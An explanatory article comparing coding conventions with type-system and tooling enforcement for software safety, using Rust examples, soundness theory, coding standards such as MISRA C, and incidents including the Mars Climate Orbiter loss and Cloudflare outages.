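# Type systems and architectural enforcement versus coding conventions for software safety

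## What is the difference between enforcing a rule and asking people to follow it?

Programmers have many rules for avoiding errors. Some protect against attack or data loss, such as never using a piece of memory after giving it back to the system. Others only keep a large program understandable. A team can uphold any such rule through a coding convention or through structural enforcement. A coding convention is a written rule about how to write code that depends on people or AI agents remembering it and choosing to follow it. With structural enforcement, the team sets up the language, the tools or the layout of the program so that a machine rejects or blocks code that breaks the rule.

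Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language. In many languages, a program called a compiler translates that text into instructions a computer can run. The compiler also checks the text, and produces no runnable program if the text breaks the language's rules. Those rules often include a static type system, which determines where each kind of value, such as a number or a piece of text, may be used. The compiler applies these rules before the program runs. Programmers also divide larger programs into named parts called modules, each often one file or folder. A module offers some of its functions and data to the rest of the program and can keep the others private.

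### One rule at six strengths

Suppose an online shop stores prices in dollars but gets delivery charges in cents, and its programmers have a rule never to mix the two. A $20 book with 499 cents of delivery should cost $24.99. But the computer stores both amounts as plain numbers, and 20 plus 499 is 519. If a programmer forgets the rule and adds them, the shop charges the customer $5.19 or $519, depending on whether later code treats the total as cents or dollars.

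A rule is weakest when it is just a line in the project's style guide. It works when the programmer has read it, remembers it, and recognises when it applies. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because a rule of about this strength was broken. The interface documents required thruster data in metric units, and the navigators assumed the data met that requirement. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), ground software wrote the data in pound-seconds instead of newton-seconds, which made the thrusters' effect look 4.45 times too small. The error built up over the nine-month flight, and the craft reached Mars about 170 kilometres lower than planned. Engineers had noticed discrepancies in the tracking data months earlier, but reported them only informally.

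AI coding agents now read style guides too. These systems read a code repository (a project's stored files), edit files and run tests over many steps to complete a task. An agent's style guide is a context file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that holds the project's rules. According to *Agent READMEs* (2025), developers use these files to record architecture, test commands and coding conventions so that they don't have to explain them again in every session. The agent copies the file into its prompt, the text that the model works from, and keeps it there for the whole session (*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, 2026). *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories with such a file. However, including a rule in the prompt does not enforce it. *How Claude remembers your project*, part of Anthropic's manual for its coding agent Claude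 Code, describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". Developers who need to block an action regardless of the model's output need a hook, a script that runs before the agent acts and can stop it.

A naming convention can make a mistake visible. If every variable (a named slot for a value) that holds cents ends in `Cents`, and every one that holds dollars ends in `Dollars`, then `priceDollars + shippingCents` looks wrong at a glance. Programmer Joel Spolsky's essay *Making Wrong Code Look Wrong* (Joel on Software, 2005) applies this idea to text that web users type in, which can carry malicious code into a page. Variables holding unsafe text have names that begin with `us`, and those holding safe text have names that begin with `s`, so a reader can check each line by itself. The compiler can't detect a mix-up, since both are just text, and the method works only "as long as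 the coding convention is adhered to". Spolsky also describes how a convention can decay. Microsoft's Word and Excel teams used prefixes to show what a number meant, such as a row or a column. Documentation writers on the Windows team apparently misread the idea and used prefixes for the storage format, which the compiler already tracked, and that nearly useless version was the one that spread.

Many teams also have a second programmer read each change before it joins the shared code, and hosting services can enforce this. GitHub's *about protected branches* explains how a team can block changes to the official copy of its code that lack an approving review, and cancel an approval when new edits arrive after it. The software checks only that somebody approved the change, not that they noticed a mistake such as mixing cents with dollars.

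A linter scans source code for patterns that break stated rules and reports them. The shop could write a linter rule that flags any sum of a name ending in `Cents` and a name ending in `Dollars`. The rule depends on the names, so it would miss an amount stored as `total`. ESLint, a linter for JavaScript, gives each rule a severity, according to the *Configure Rules* page of its manual. A rule set to "warn" prints a message but doesn't change the exit code, which is the number a program returns when it finishes and which other tools read as pass or fail. The programmer can fix the problem or ignore the message.

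When the same rule is set to "error", a violation makes the linter's run fail. Teams can run the linter in continuous integration (CI), which checks each proposed change automatically. If the team marks the check as required, GitHub refuses the merge until the check's status is "successful", "skipped" or "neutral". The rule goes from convention to enforcement when a violation blocks the merge instead of only producing a warning, even if the linter searches for exactly the same pattern.

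The strongest version gives cents and dollars distinct types that nobody can add together. In Rust, a language with a strict type system, it looks like this:

```rust
struct Cents(i64);
struct Dollars(i64);

let price = Dollars(20);
let shipping = Cents(499);
let total = price + shipping; // compiler error
```

Each `struct` line wraps an ordinary whole number (`i64`) in a new type, which Rust programmers call the newtype pattern. The types must be distinct for the compiler to catch a mix-up. *Item 6*, a chapter on the pattern in an online guide to Rust, retells the Mars loss three times in code: with the units in comments, with a type alias (a second name for an existing type), and with distinct types. The first two versions compile and use the wrong number. In the third, the compiler reports that it expected `NewtonSeconds` and found `PoundForceSeconds`. In the example from The Rust Book's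 *Advanced Types*, a function that takes `Millimeters` likewise won't accept `Meters` or even a plain number. The new types also start with no operations, so at first even adding cents to cents fails to compile. Google's *Newtype Pattern*, a lesson in the company's Rust course, has programmers choose deliberately which operations to allow. For money, it makes sense to allow adding cents to cents but not multiplying cents by cents.

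Distinct types also leave reviewers less code to check. Gregg (2005), in *making wrong code produce compiler errors*, a reply to Spolsky on a Microsoft blog, wrote that prefixes would mean searching the entire codebase during a security review, while types would leave one file to check. In the shop's program, that file would be a module containing the two types, with their inner numbers private, and the one function that converts dollars to cents by multiplying by 100. A commenter on Gregg's post noted that the function that finally receives the value must also require the special type. If the shop's payment function still accepts a bare number, the compiler has no special type to check the argument against.

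### The arithmetic of rare slips

Careful people follow conventions nearly all the time, and in a small program that may be good enough. Size changes this. Suppose the cents-and-dollars rule applies in 10,000 places and programmers slip in one place out of 1,000. The expected number of violations is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The chance that there are none at all is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

so the program contains at least one violation with a probability of 99.995%. Now add review that catches 90% of the slips. The rate of surviving slips drops to one in 10,000 and the expected number to one, but the chance of at least one is still 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. To push that chance down to 1%, reviewers would have to catch 99.9% of the slips.

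Distinct types reduce the other number, the 10,000. Programmers still slip just as often, but the compiler rejects any attempt to add `Cents` to `Dollars`. It cannot check the few places where a plain number is first given a type, such as when the program reads a delivery charge from a file and declares it to be `Cents`. If there are ten such places and the slip rate stays at one in 1,000, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%, before any code review.

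Real slips cluster, although the calculation above treats them as independent. A programmer who believes that the delivery company quotes dollars will get every function that touches delivery wrong, and colleagues who copy that code will copy the mistake. As long as the average rate holds, clustering leaves the expected number of violations at ten but lowers the chance of having any. Suppose the 10,000 places fall into 1,000 batches of ten, and each batch has a one in 1,000 chance of being entirely wrong. The chance of at least one violation then falls from 99.995% to 63%. If a single belief governs all 10,000 places, the chance is only 0.1%, but when it happens every place is wrong. Clustering also weakens review, because a reviewer who learned the units from the same mistaken document as the author will miss the same errors, and a second reviewer who used that document adds little.

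Coding agents' slips also cluster. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) instructed Claude Code to begin every function it wrote with a fixed comment, and analysed 1,650 sessions, mostly with the since-superseded model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function in a session. The decline was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions, and McMillan noticed it during the analysis rather than setting out to test it. Compliance also differed by 26.2 percentage points between two tasks with similar numbers of functions. A single slip rate for an agent therefore hides considerable variation, and the 99.995% above is best read as the answer for an idealised program.

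### What enforcement costs

A sound checker, meaning one that never accepts a bad program, will also reject some good ones. The Rust Book, Rust's introductory textbook, says that the compiler "might reject a correct program", because no analysis can settle every question about what code will do. This is acceptable because a wrongly rejected program inconveniences a programmer, while a wrongly accepted one would leave nobody able to rely on the language's guarantees. The shop would run into small cases of this immediately. For example, comparing zero dollars with zero cents is harmless because they are the same amount, but the compiler would reject the comparison until somebody wrote a conversion.

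Programmers also spend time satisfying the checker. A number wrapped in a new type loses the operations it had, and *Item 6* acknowledges that the result is tedious: programmers must reach inside the wrapper throughout the code and write boilerplate to restore abilities such as printing. Types can also hide information from the reader. Joel on Software argues that in C++, where programmers can redefine multiplication, nobody can tell what `i = j * 5` does without finding the types of `i` and `j`, perhaps in other files, whereas a prefix in a variable's name is visible on the line itself. This is a fair point in favour of good names, but it hardly argues against types, since a team can use both.

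Some rules can't be stated in a form that a machine can check. The common conventions Spolsky lists include "Keep functions short" and a warning against using macros, which are shorthand that expands into code, to build a private programming language. A linter can enforce a version of the first once somebody picks a maximum number of lines, but that number will be wrong for some functions. The second has no obvious test. For context files, Anthropic recommends "Use 2-space indentation" over "Format code properly" because a reader can verify the former. A rule that can't be made specific in this way has to stay a convention.

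Enforcement also covers only what the machine can check. *Item 6* retells the Mars loss with both functions in one program, where the compiler can compare them. In the real mission, one program passed the numbers to another in a data file, and NASA found that the file did not match its written specification. Distinct types inside each program would not have caught the mismatch unless the file also recorded its units and the receiving program checked them. Types can also miss data entry errors. *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports one such error at a South Korean exchange. In February 2026, a Bithumb employee paying out rewards for a promotion entered bitcoin instead of Korean won and credited about 620,000 bitcoins to 249 users. A type check would accept that entry, because an amount of bitcoin is a valid value of type bitcoin,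 but a limit on the size of a payout might have blocked it.

### The comparison with workplace safety

CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency, ranks measures against workplace hazards in five levels, from most to least preferred: eliminate the hazard, substitute something safer, install engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, set administrative controls such as training and work practices, and issue protective equipment. The top three rank higher because they need little human action to work. By this ranking, a style guide is an administrative control, and a blocking CI check resembles a barrier. Distinct money types come close to elimination, because a sum that mixes them never reaches a running program. Engineering controls can cost more upfront but tend to cost less to run, and elimination is often cheapest at the design stage. Similarly, two money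 types take minutes to add on the first day of a project and far longer once thousands of functions pass bare numbers around.

There is evidence for this ranking. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) synthesised 100 studies in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* and found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, particularly when they did not depend on anyone's "decision-to-use". Safety training was ineffective on its own, though it may still help alongside other measures. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and all of them concerned bodily injury. The review therefore supports the general principle that protection works better when it does not depend on a choice, but its figures cannot be applied to code. The analogy is also weaker for rules about meaning or clarity, because they involve no physical hazard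 that a barrier could contain.

People sometimes bypass the barriers that enforce a rule. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports a survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that workers bypass safeguards, temporarily or permanently, on 27.2% of machines. These are volunteers' impressions rather than inspectors' counts, but the reasons for bypassing safeguards are plausible. Usually the guard slows a task down or prevents it, especially when someone is trying to clear a fault. Of the respondents, 45.4% had seen movable guards defeated frequently or permanently, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. Programmers can similarly bypass checks through escape hatches, which are features that switch a check off locally.

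## Which errors can a type system rule out, and which does it miss?

A compiler can reject a sum of cents and dollars if the programmer gave the two amounts different types. A sound type system rejects every program that contains an error its designers meant to exclude, but they may have meant to exclude only a few kinds of error.

### What the soundness theorem covers

Robin Milner first stated the theorem while working on the language ML. *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (Milner, 1978) defines what every expression in a small language evaluates to, including a special value, "wrong", for runs that fail. It then proves that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong", because a well-typed expression always evaluates to something that has a type, and "wrong" has none. A run fails only if the program uses something other than true or false as the condition of an "if", or calls something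 that is not a function. The theorem does not rule out programs that compute the wrong answer.

The theorem lets a compiler omit run-time type checks, which makes the program faster. But Milner's checker rejected some useful programs. For example, consider a function that applies a second function to both halves of a pair. Given `reverse`, a list of numbers and a list of names, it should return both lists reversed, but the checker required the two halves to have the same type.

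Timany, Krebbers and colleagues explain in *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (2024) that Milner's proof method was hard to extend to languages with features such as changeable memory and concurrency. In *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness* (1994), Wright and Felleisen instead treated a running program as text that a machine rewrites one step at a time. They proved soundness for the core of Standard ML. According to *The Power of Syntax*, a Harvard course note, the proof kept the same structure as they added features. Robert Harper later reorganised the argument into the two theorems that textbooks now use. The notation e : τ means "expression e has type τ".

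- **Progress:** if e : τ, then either e is a finished value or it can take a step.
- **Preservation:** if e : τ and e steps to e′, then e′ : τ.

The typing rule for sums is that if e₁ : num and e₂ : num, then e₁ + e₂ : num. In the expression (20 + 5) + 3, 20 and 5 are numbers, so 20 + 5 has type num. Since 3 is also a number, the whole expression has type num. It isn't a finished value, so by progress it must have a next step, in which the machine replaces 20 + 5 with 25. By preservation, the result, 25 + 3, must still have type num, as the typing rule also implies. One more step gives 28, a finished value of type num.

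Harper's textbook chapter *Type Safety* proves this for every expression in a small language. For example, in a well-typed sum e₁ + e₂, both sides must have type num, because only the rule above could have given the sum a type. The proof is by induction, so it can assume both theorems for e₁ and e₂. If e₁ steps to e₁′, then e₁′ has type num by that assumption, and so does e₁′ + e₂, as preservation requires. For progress, if either side is not yet a value, it can take a step, and so can the sum. If both sides are values of type num, they must be numbers, and the machine can add them.

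By contrast, 20 + "5" adds a number to a piece of text. No typing rule covers this, so the checker rejects it. If the program ran anyway, the machine would reach the sum and have no rule for continuing, which theorists call being stuck. The two theorems together guarantee that a well-typed program never gets stuck.

The expression 3 / 0 is well typed, because it divides a number by a number, but it has no next step. *Type Safety* gives two remedies. The designers can strengthen the types until no well-typed program divides by zero, or they can have the running program check each divisor and stop with an error if it is zero. Most languages use run-time checks, because a type checker usually can't predict whether a divisor will be zero without rejecting too many good programs. A language with these checks can still be sound, but its progress theorem needs a third outcome: a well-typed expression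 is a finished value, can take a step, or has raised a checked error.

### Putting more rules into the types

Java's designers chose to check for missing values at run time. A variable that should hold an object may instead hold `null`, meaning no object, and the program stops with an error if it tries to use the missing object. According to *Who doesn't want unsound type systems?* (2018), this choice let Java accept many more correct programs than a null-aware type system could have at the time. In later languages such as Kotlin, the type checker tracks which variables may be null.

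An option type makes the possibility of absence part of the type. Suppose the shop looks up a discount code that may not exist, with prices in cents and subtraction of cents allowed:

```rust
let discount: Option<Cents> = find_discount("SPRING");
let total = price - discount; // compiler error

let total = match discount {
    Some(amount) => price - amount,
    None => price,
};
```

The first attempt fails because an `Option<Cents>` is not a `Cents`. To get the amount, the programmer has to specify what happens when there isn't one. Rust's `Result` type does the same for operations that can fail. It holds either `Ok` with a value or `Err` with a description of the problem.

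Null checking lets a type system catch more bugs. In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) took 400 fixed bugs from public JavaScript projects, went back to the code just before each fix, and added types to see whether a checker would have reported the bug. Version 2.0 of TypeScript, a typed extension of JavaScript, introduced an option that stops most types from including null. This option made 22 more of the bugs detectable than in the previous version, an increase of 58%.

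`Option` is an example of a sum type, a type whose values take one of several listed forms. The shop could describe its orders with another:

```rust
enum Order {
    Basket,
    Paid { receipt: Receipt },
    Shipped { receipt: Receipt, tracking: TrackingNumber },
}
```

Rust requires a `match` on an order to cover every form the order can take. If the shop later adds `Refunded`, each `match` that doesn't cover it stops compiling, and the errors show the programmer which places to update. A `match` with a catch-all case still compiles, because the catch-all covers the new form, so the compiler doesn't point out that it may need updating.

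The definition also makes some bad data impossible to write. A programmer could instead store an order as two true-or-false fields, `paid` and `shipped`, plus an optional tracking number. Those fields allow eight combinations, but only three make sense: in the basket, paid but not shipped, and paid and shipped with a tracking number. The other five include an order that the shop has shipped but nobody has paid for. With the `enum`, code that creates a shipped order without a receipt doesn't compile.

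*Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes how a mismatch of this kind took down part of Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites. Code in Lua, a language without static types, handled the results of security rules. If a result's `action` field was "execute", the code relied on a separate `execute` object also being present. Engineers used an emergency control to switch off a rule with this action, which they had never done before. The program skipped the rule and never created the object, but `action` still held "execute", so the next lookup failed. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The bug had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare writes that strong type systems prevent this kind of error, and its replacement program in Rust did not have it. A sum type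 would prevent the error by storing the results inside the `Execute` form, so that neither could exist without the other.

Types can also control the order of calls, a technique called typestate. The programmer gives each stage of a process its own type:

```rust
fn pay(order: Unpaid, card: Card) -> Result<Paid, CardDeclined>
fn ship(order: Paid) -> Shipped
```

These lines show only what each function takes and returns. Calling `ship` on an unpaid order is a type error. This works only if `pay` is the only source of `Paid` values, so the programmer has to put the type in a module that keeps its contents private. Progress and preservation don't guarantee that privacy. Timany and colleagues point out that one can prove both theorems for a language whose privacy mechanism is completely broken.

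Most languages also let a programmer ship the same order twice by mistake, because the variable `order` still holds a paid order after `ship(order)`. Rust rejects the second call because of its ownership rules, which its designers introduced for managing memory.

### Ownership, borrowing and a bug that C accepts

A program asks the system for memory when it needs to store something whose size it can't know in advance, and has to give that memory back later. In C, the programmer does both by hand:

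```c
char *name = malloc(6);   // ask for six bytes
strcpy(name, "Alice");
free(name);               // give them back
printf("%s\n", name);     // use them anyway
```

The last line is a use-after-free bug. `name` still contains the address of the six bytes, but the system may already have given them to another part of the program. The line might print "Alice", print part of another customer's data, or crash. An attacker who can influence what is now stored there may be able to take over the program. Some C compilers warn about a case this obvious, but the language doesn't require them to reject it. They are much less likely to detect the bug when the `free` and the later use are in different files.

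Rust attaches the duty to free memory to a variable. Rust's *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter of the language's textbook, gives three rules. Each value has an owner, it has only one owner at a time, and when the owner goes out of scope (the program leaves the stretch of code where that name is valid) Rust frees the value. The compiler checks the rules before the program runs, so they don't slow it down. Here is the same bug in Rust:

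```rust
let name = String::from("Alice");
drop(name);
println!("{name}"); // error: borrow of moved value
```

The first line makes `name` the owner of the text. The second passes the text to the function `drop`, and ownership moves to the function's parameter. `drop` does nothing with the text, but when it ends, its parameter goes out of scope and Rust frees the memory. The third line uses `name` after it has lost ownership, so the compiler rejects the program.

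The same rules prevent freeing memory twice. After `let s2 = s1`, both variables would contain the address of the same text and try to free it when they went out of scope, so Rust invalidates `s1`. The rules also complete the typestate example, because `ship(order)` moves the order into the function and the caller cannot ship it again.

Moving every value would be impractical, since a function that only reads a name would have to hand it back afterwards. Rust therefore lets code borrow a value through a reference, which gives access without ownership. A reference may not outlast the value it refers to. At any moment a value may also have either one mutable reference, which can change it, or any number of read-only ones, but never both. The reason for the second restriction shows up with a growing list:

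```rust
let mut prices = vec![20, 35, 50];
let first = &prices[0];
prices.push(15);      // compiler error
println!("{first}");
```

A list occupies one block of memory. If the block is full when `push` adds an item, Rust allocates a larger block, copies the items across and frees the old one. `first` would then refer to freed memory, which is the same bug as in C, even though the programmer never called `free`. Brown University's *References and Borrowing* states the principle that "data should never be aliased and mutated at the same time", where aliased means reachable by more than one route. If the programmer prints `first` before the `push`, the code compiles, because a borrow ends at its last use.

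This restriction also prevents data races. Rheinwerk Computing's *What Is Borrowing in Rust Programming?* defines a data race as several references to the same data, at least one of which modifies it, with nothing to synchronise access. Suppose the shop has five copies of a book, and two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) each sell one. Both read 5, subtract one and write 4, so the count is 4 when only three copies are left. In Rust, each thread would need a mutable reference to the count, and two mutable references to it can't exist at once, so the compiler rejects the program. The usual solution is a lock, which gives the mutable reference to one thread at a time.

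Rust does not prevent every timing error. If a thread checks under the lock that one book remains, releases the lock, and takes it again to record the sale, another thread can sell the last book in between. Each access is synchronised, so this is not a data race, but the shop has sold the same book twice. Two threads can also wait forever for each other's locks.

Parts of Rust's libraries use `unsafe`, which allows operations that the compiler can't check. Progress and preservation apply only to programs that are well typed throughout, so they don't cover these libraries. A newer kind of proof shows that a piece of code behaves safely when other code uses it, whatever that piece does internally. Timany and colleagues report a machine-checked proof of this kind for a significant subset of Rust, and *Mechanized verification of type systems using Iris* (Krebbers, 2026) presents the method as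 a way to give types to "unsafe" code.

### Correct types, wrong program

None of the rules so far would catch the error if the shop's program subtracted the delivery charge instead of adding it, because subtracting cents from cents still gives cents. The checker would also miss the error if the owner asked for free delivery above $50 and the programmer typed $500, or if the owner asked for $50 but meant $500.

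Such logic errors make up most of the bugs that type checkers miss and leave to testing and review. Gao and colleagues sorted the bugs in their sample that neither TypeScript nor Flow, a similar checker from Facebook, could detect. The largest group, at 55%, was general failures to do what the specification required. Narrower kinds of logic error, such as wrong or incomplete conditions, brought the total to 78%. The next largest group was text with the wrong content, such as a bad web address, which a checker treats like any other text. These figures probably overstate the share of logic errors in everyday programming, because the sample contained only bugs that had reached a project's shared code, after programmers had caught many simpler mistakes.

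Programs can also stop on purpose. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes such a case. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file that lists its features, the traits of a request it considers. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network. On the morning of the outage, engineers changed a database's permissions, which gave the query that builds the file access to a second set of tables. The query didn't specify a database, so it returned duplicate rows, and the file grew past 200 features.

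The new version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling program, written in Rust, reserved memory for at most 200 features, which had seemed generous because the model used about 60. When the file exceeded that limit, the program's check produced an `Err`. The code then called `unwrap` on the result, which returns the value inside an `Ok` but makes the program panic (Rust's term for stopping on an error) if the result is an `Err`. Visitors to sites behind the new program saw error pages. Restoring most traffic took about three hours, and Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

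The type system did what its designers promised. Nothing read invalid memory, and a panic is a checked error, the third outcome that the progress theorem allows. `Result` required the programmer to handle possible failure, and `unwrap` was a valid way to do so. But the type system couldn't determine whether it was acceptable for the program to stop. A team can set Rust's linter to block calls to `unwrap`, but somebody still has to decide what the code should do instead.

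A program that keeps running after an error can also do harm. Cloudflare's older program received the same bad file and did not crash, but it gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots therefore blocked many real visitors, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. After the December outage, Cloudflare said it was changing such code to log the error and fall back to a known good state, or to let traffic through unscored. That seems right for a bot score, but a program that calculates customers' bills should probably stop when it meets an error like this.

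### Languages that give up soundness on purpose

Gradually typed languages let programmers add types to one part of a program and leave the rest unchecked. In TypeScript, the compiler checks the types, then deletes them and produces ordinary JavaScript. Its designers chose convenience and compatibility with JavaScript over soundness, so programs like this one pass the checker:

```typescript
const order: { price: number } = JSON.parse('{"price": "20"}');
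const total = order.price + 5;
```

`JSON.parse` turns text from outside the program into data of type `any`, which TypeScript allows the programmer to use as any other type. Suppose a programmer annotates a parsed price as a number, but it is actually the text "20". The checker reports no error. When the program adds 5, JavaScript joins the two into "205", and the shop charges $205 for a $25 order. TypeScript is unsound even without `any`, meaning that a value may not match the type the checker gives it. For example, unless the team turns on an extra option, the checker treats the third item of a two-item list of numbers as a number, when it is actually `undefined`.

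*A Spectrum of Type Soundness and Performance* (Greenman and Felleisen, 2018) describes at least three approaches to mixing typed and untyped code. The first is to check values fully as they pass from untyped code into typed code. In the example, the program would stop with an error because the price is not a number. These checks can slow a program considerably. The second, used by TypeScript, is to delete the types and run no checks, which Greenman and Felleisen call "garbage in, garbage out". The third is a compromise that checks only the outer shape of a value at first, for instance that it is a list, and then checks each item when typed code reads it.

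Soundness has traditionally served as an objective measure of a type system's robustness, according to *Are unsound type systems wrong?* (2018). But an unsound checker can accept more of the correct programs that people already write. For a team with a large body of JavaScript, an unsound checker that fits the existing code is likely to be more useful than a sound one that would require a rewrite. The team's programmers can't treat an annotation as proof of a value's type, however, so they have to check data at run time where it enters the program, either with their own code or with a library.

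### Types that state more

Refinement types and dependent types take up the other remedy for division by zero, strengthening the types until the error can't pass the checker. A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached. Liquid Haskell, a tool that adds refinement types to the language Haskell, reads them from special comments:

```haskell
{-@ average :: Int -> {n:Int | n /= 0} -> Int @-}
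average total n = total `div` n
```

The part in braces means "a whole number n that is not zero". Wherever the program calls `average`, the tool sends this condition to an automatic solver, which tries to prove it from the surrounding code. A call inside `if orders > 0` passes, but a call with no such test fails until the programmer adds one. Solvers handle simple arithmetic well, but they sometimes fail to prove conditions that are true. The programmer then has to work out whether the code is wrong or the solver needs a hint.

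With dependent types, a type can contain values that the program computes. In Lean, a language for both programming and proofs, the first line of a function that joins two lists can state how long the result is:

```lean
def append (xs : Vector α n) (ys : Vector α m) : Vector α (n + m)
```

In Lean, a function's type can specify the length of the list it returns, so code that loses an item doesn't type-check. Such types can express almost any property that a mathematician could write down, including that a sorting function sorts correctly, but the programmer has to supply the proof. Even small facts can need a proof. For example, if a function expects a list of length m + n, Lean won't automatically accept one of length n + m, and the programmer must cite the theorem that the order of addition doesn't matter. When the code changes, the proofs often have to change too, although AI systems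 can now do much of this work.

The programmer also has to state the right property. If the type of a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The type must also require that the output contain exactly the items of the input.

Stronger types would have only partly helped Cloudflare. A type for "a list of at most 200 features" would have forced the program to check the file's length before using it, but the program already did that. Because the file came from outside, no proof could have guaranteed that it would pass the check, and a programmer would still have had to choose what to do when it failed.

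## How well do coding standards and code review work by themselves?

C compilers accept many dangerous programs, including some that use memory after freeing it. Engineers nevertheless write much of the software for cars and spacecraft in C. To keep errors out, they have long relied on coding standards, which are collections of coding conventions, and on having colleagues review each change.

### What the standards require

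A consortium of British car companies published the first edition of MISRA C in 1998, and other industries later adopted it. MISRA C restricts programmers to a subset of C that leaves out the features most likely to cause trouble. The 2004 edition has 141 rules. *Language subsetting in an industrial context* (Hatton, 2005) paraphrases one as requiring braces around the body of every `if`, `while` and `for`, and another as allowing each function only one exit point. *The Challenge of Using C in Safety-Critical Applications* cites a rule that every `switch`, C's rough equivalent of Rust's `match`, must have a default case, and expresses doubt that such rules reduce errors at run time. Like a catch-all in Rust, a default case can even keep the compiler from warning about a missing case.

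A tool can check all three of these rules by reading the code. Whether code follows other rules depends on the values it handles when it runs. For example, if a program multiplies two 16-bit variables that both hold 65,535, the result is too large for C's ordinary signed integer, and the language does not define what happens next. No tool can always work out which values will reach a multiplication. AdaCore, a maker of programming tools, explains that a checker for such a rule either misses some violations or catches them all but may raise many false alarms.

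CERT C, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, concentrates on security. Two of its rules forbid accessing freed memory and calling `system()`, which passes text to the operating system to run as a command. A linter can find every call to `system()` by name, but whether a program uses freed memory may depend on the path it takes through the code. Some of CERT C's guidance is more flexible than a ban, but no tool can check it. In an example from Embedded Computing Design's *Developing a safe, secure system*, MISRA C bans a construct that CERT C tells the developer to "be aware" of.

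Holzmann (2006) argued in *The Power of 10* that most coding standards had little effect on what programmers did. They contained well over 100 rules, tools could check few of them thoroughly, and nobody could review hundreds of thousands of lines by hand. Holzmann, who led a software reliability group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds robotic spacecraft, proposed ten rules for safety-critical C. One forbids recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions. Another requires a fixed upper limit on every loop. A loop breaks this rule if a tool can't prove that it stays within the limit, even if it is harmless. Functions should also fit on one sheet of paper, or about 60 lines.

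The tenth rule requires code to compile with all warnings switched on and produce none, from the first day of a project. The code must also pass a daily check by at least one static analyser, a tool that looks for errors without running the code. Programmers must rewrite any code the analyser flags, even if the analyser is wrong. Holzmann argues that this is necessary because many programmers have dismissed a warning as mistaken and discovered much later that it was right.

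### Do violations point to faults?

*Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2008) tested whether lines that break MISRA rules are more likely to be faulty. The study used about 91,000 lines of C from the chip maker NXP, which made up the driver for a device that let phones receive television. The developers had not used a coding standard, so they had no reason to remove violations. Boogerd and Moonen used a tool to mark violations in 214 successive versions, then checked whether programmers later changed or deleted each marked line while fixing a fault. Fixes involved 17% of all lines in the project's history, so a rule that marked lines at random would be right 17% of the time.

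The code broke 72 of the 141 rules. According to Boogerd and Moonen, violations of nine of those rules fell on faulty lines significantly more often than chance, while violations of 29 never matched a fix. The count of nine is generous, because four of those rules had only two violations each, one of which matched a fix, and marking lines at random would do at least that well 31% of the time (1 − 0.83²). Across all the rules, well under 10% of violations were on lines that needed a fix, which is worse than random marking.

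Boogerd and Moonen (2009), in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, repeated the work on a larger and more mature part of NXP's television software. This time 10 of 88 rules predicted the location of faults, and about half never matched a fault. Only one rule did well in both projects. Three of the ten concern conversions between numeric types, and an architect on the project suspected that such conversions had caused known faults. Rust requires the programmer to write out many of the conversions that C makes silently.

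Both studies may underestimate how useful the rules are. If a fix only adds a forgotten check, it changes no existing line, so the method can't count a rule that pointed to the right place. The studies also provide no evidence about rules that the programmers never broke.

A rule that never points to a fault can still do harm, because complying with it means editing working code, and any edit can introduce a fault. In a 1984 study of IBM software, Edward Adams estimated that each correction had about a 15% chance of doing so. Boogerd and Moonen calculate that, at that rate, enforcing 61 of the 72 rules in the first project would not have been worthwhile.

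Hatton had already made this argument with a simple model. Suppose that a tool reports f real faults and g false alarms, that programmers must clear them all, and that each edit introduces a new fault with probability p. The code starts with f faults and ends with p(f + g), so compliance makes it worse whenever

p(f + g) > f.

Hatton checked seven commercial programs, about 135,000 lines in total, against the 2004 edition and estimated at least 35 false alarms for each real fault. One such false alarm is `float32 = 1.5;`, which breaks a rule because C treats 1.5 as a higher-precision number and harmlessly converts it to a lower precision. Hatton's average for commercial C is 8 real faults per 1,000 lines, which would come with 280 false alarms. Programmers responding to every warning would make 288 edits, and 15% of those edits would introduce a fault, replacing the original 8 faults with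 about 43 new ones. To break even, the chance of an edit introducing a fault would have to be 1 in 36, or about 2.8%.

The figure of 43 is almost certainly too high. Adams measured corrections of real faults, which are much riskier than putting braces around a line. A team that follows the standard from the start also has little finished code to edit. The calculation is most relevant to a team that makes a large body of old code comply all at once, and Hatton's advice to select rules carefully seems right for that case.

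Hatton also counts a warning as false if no measurements link the rule to failures, and the rule about braces is among the noisiest in both editions. Yet following it would have prevented a famous security bug. In 2014, Apple's code for checking the identity of secure websites contained the line `goto fail;` twice in a row under an `if` without braces. The `if` controlled only the first copy, so the second always ran and skipped the rest of the check. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Google's linter would have caught the bug because it checks for missing braces.

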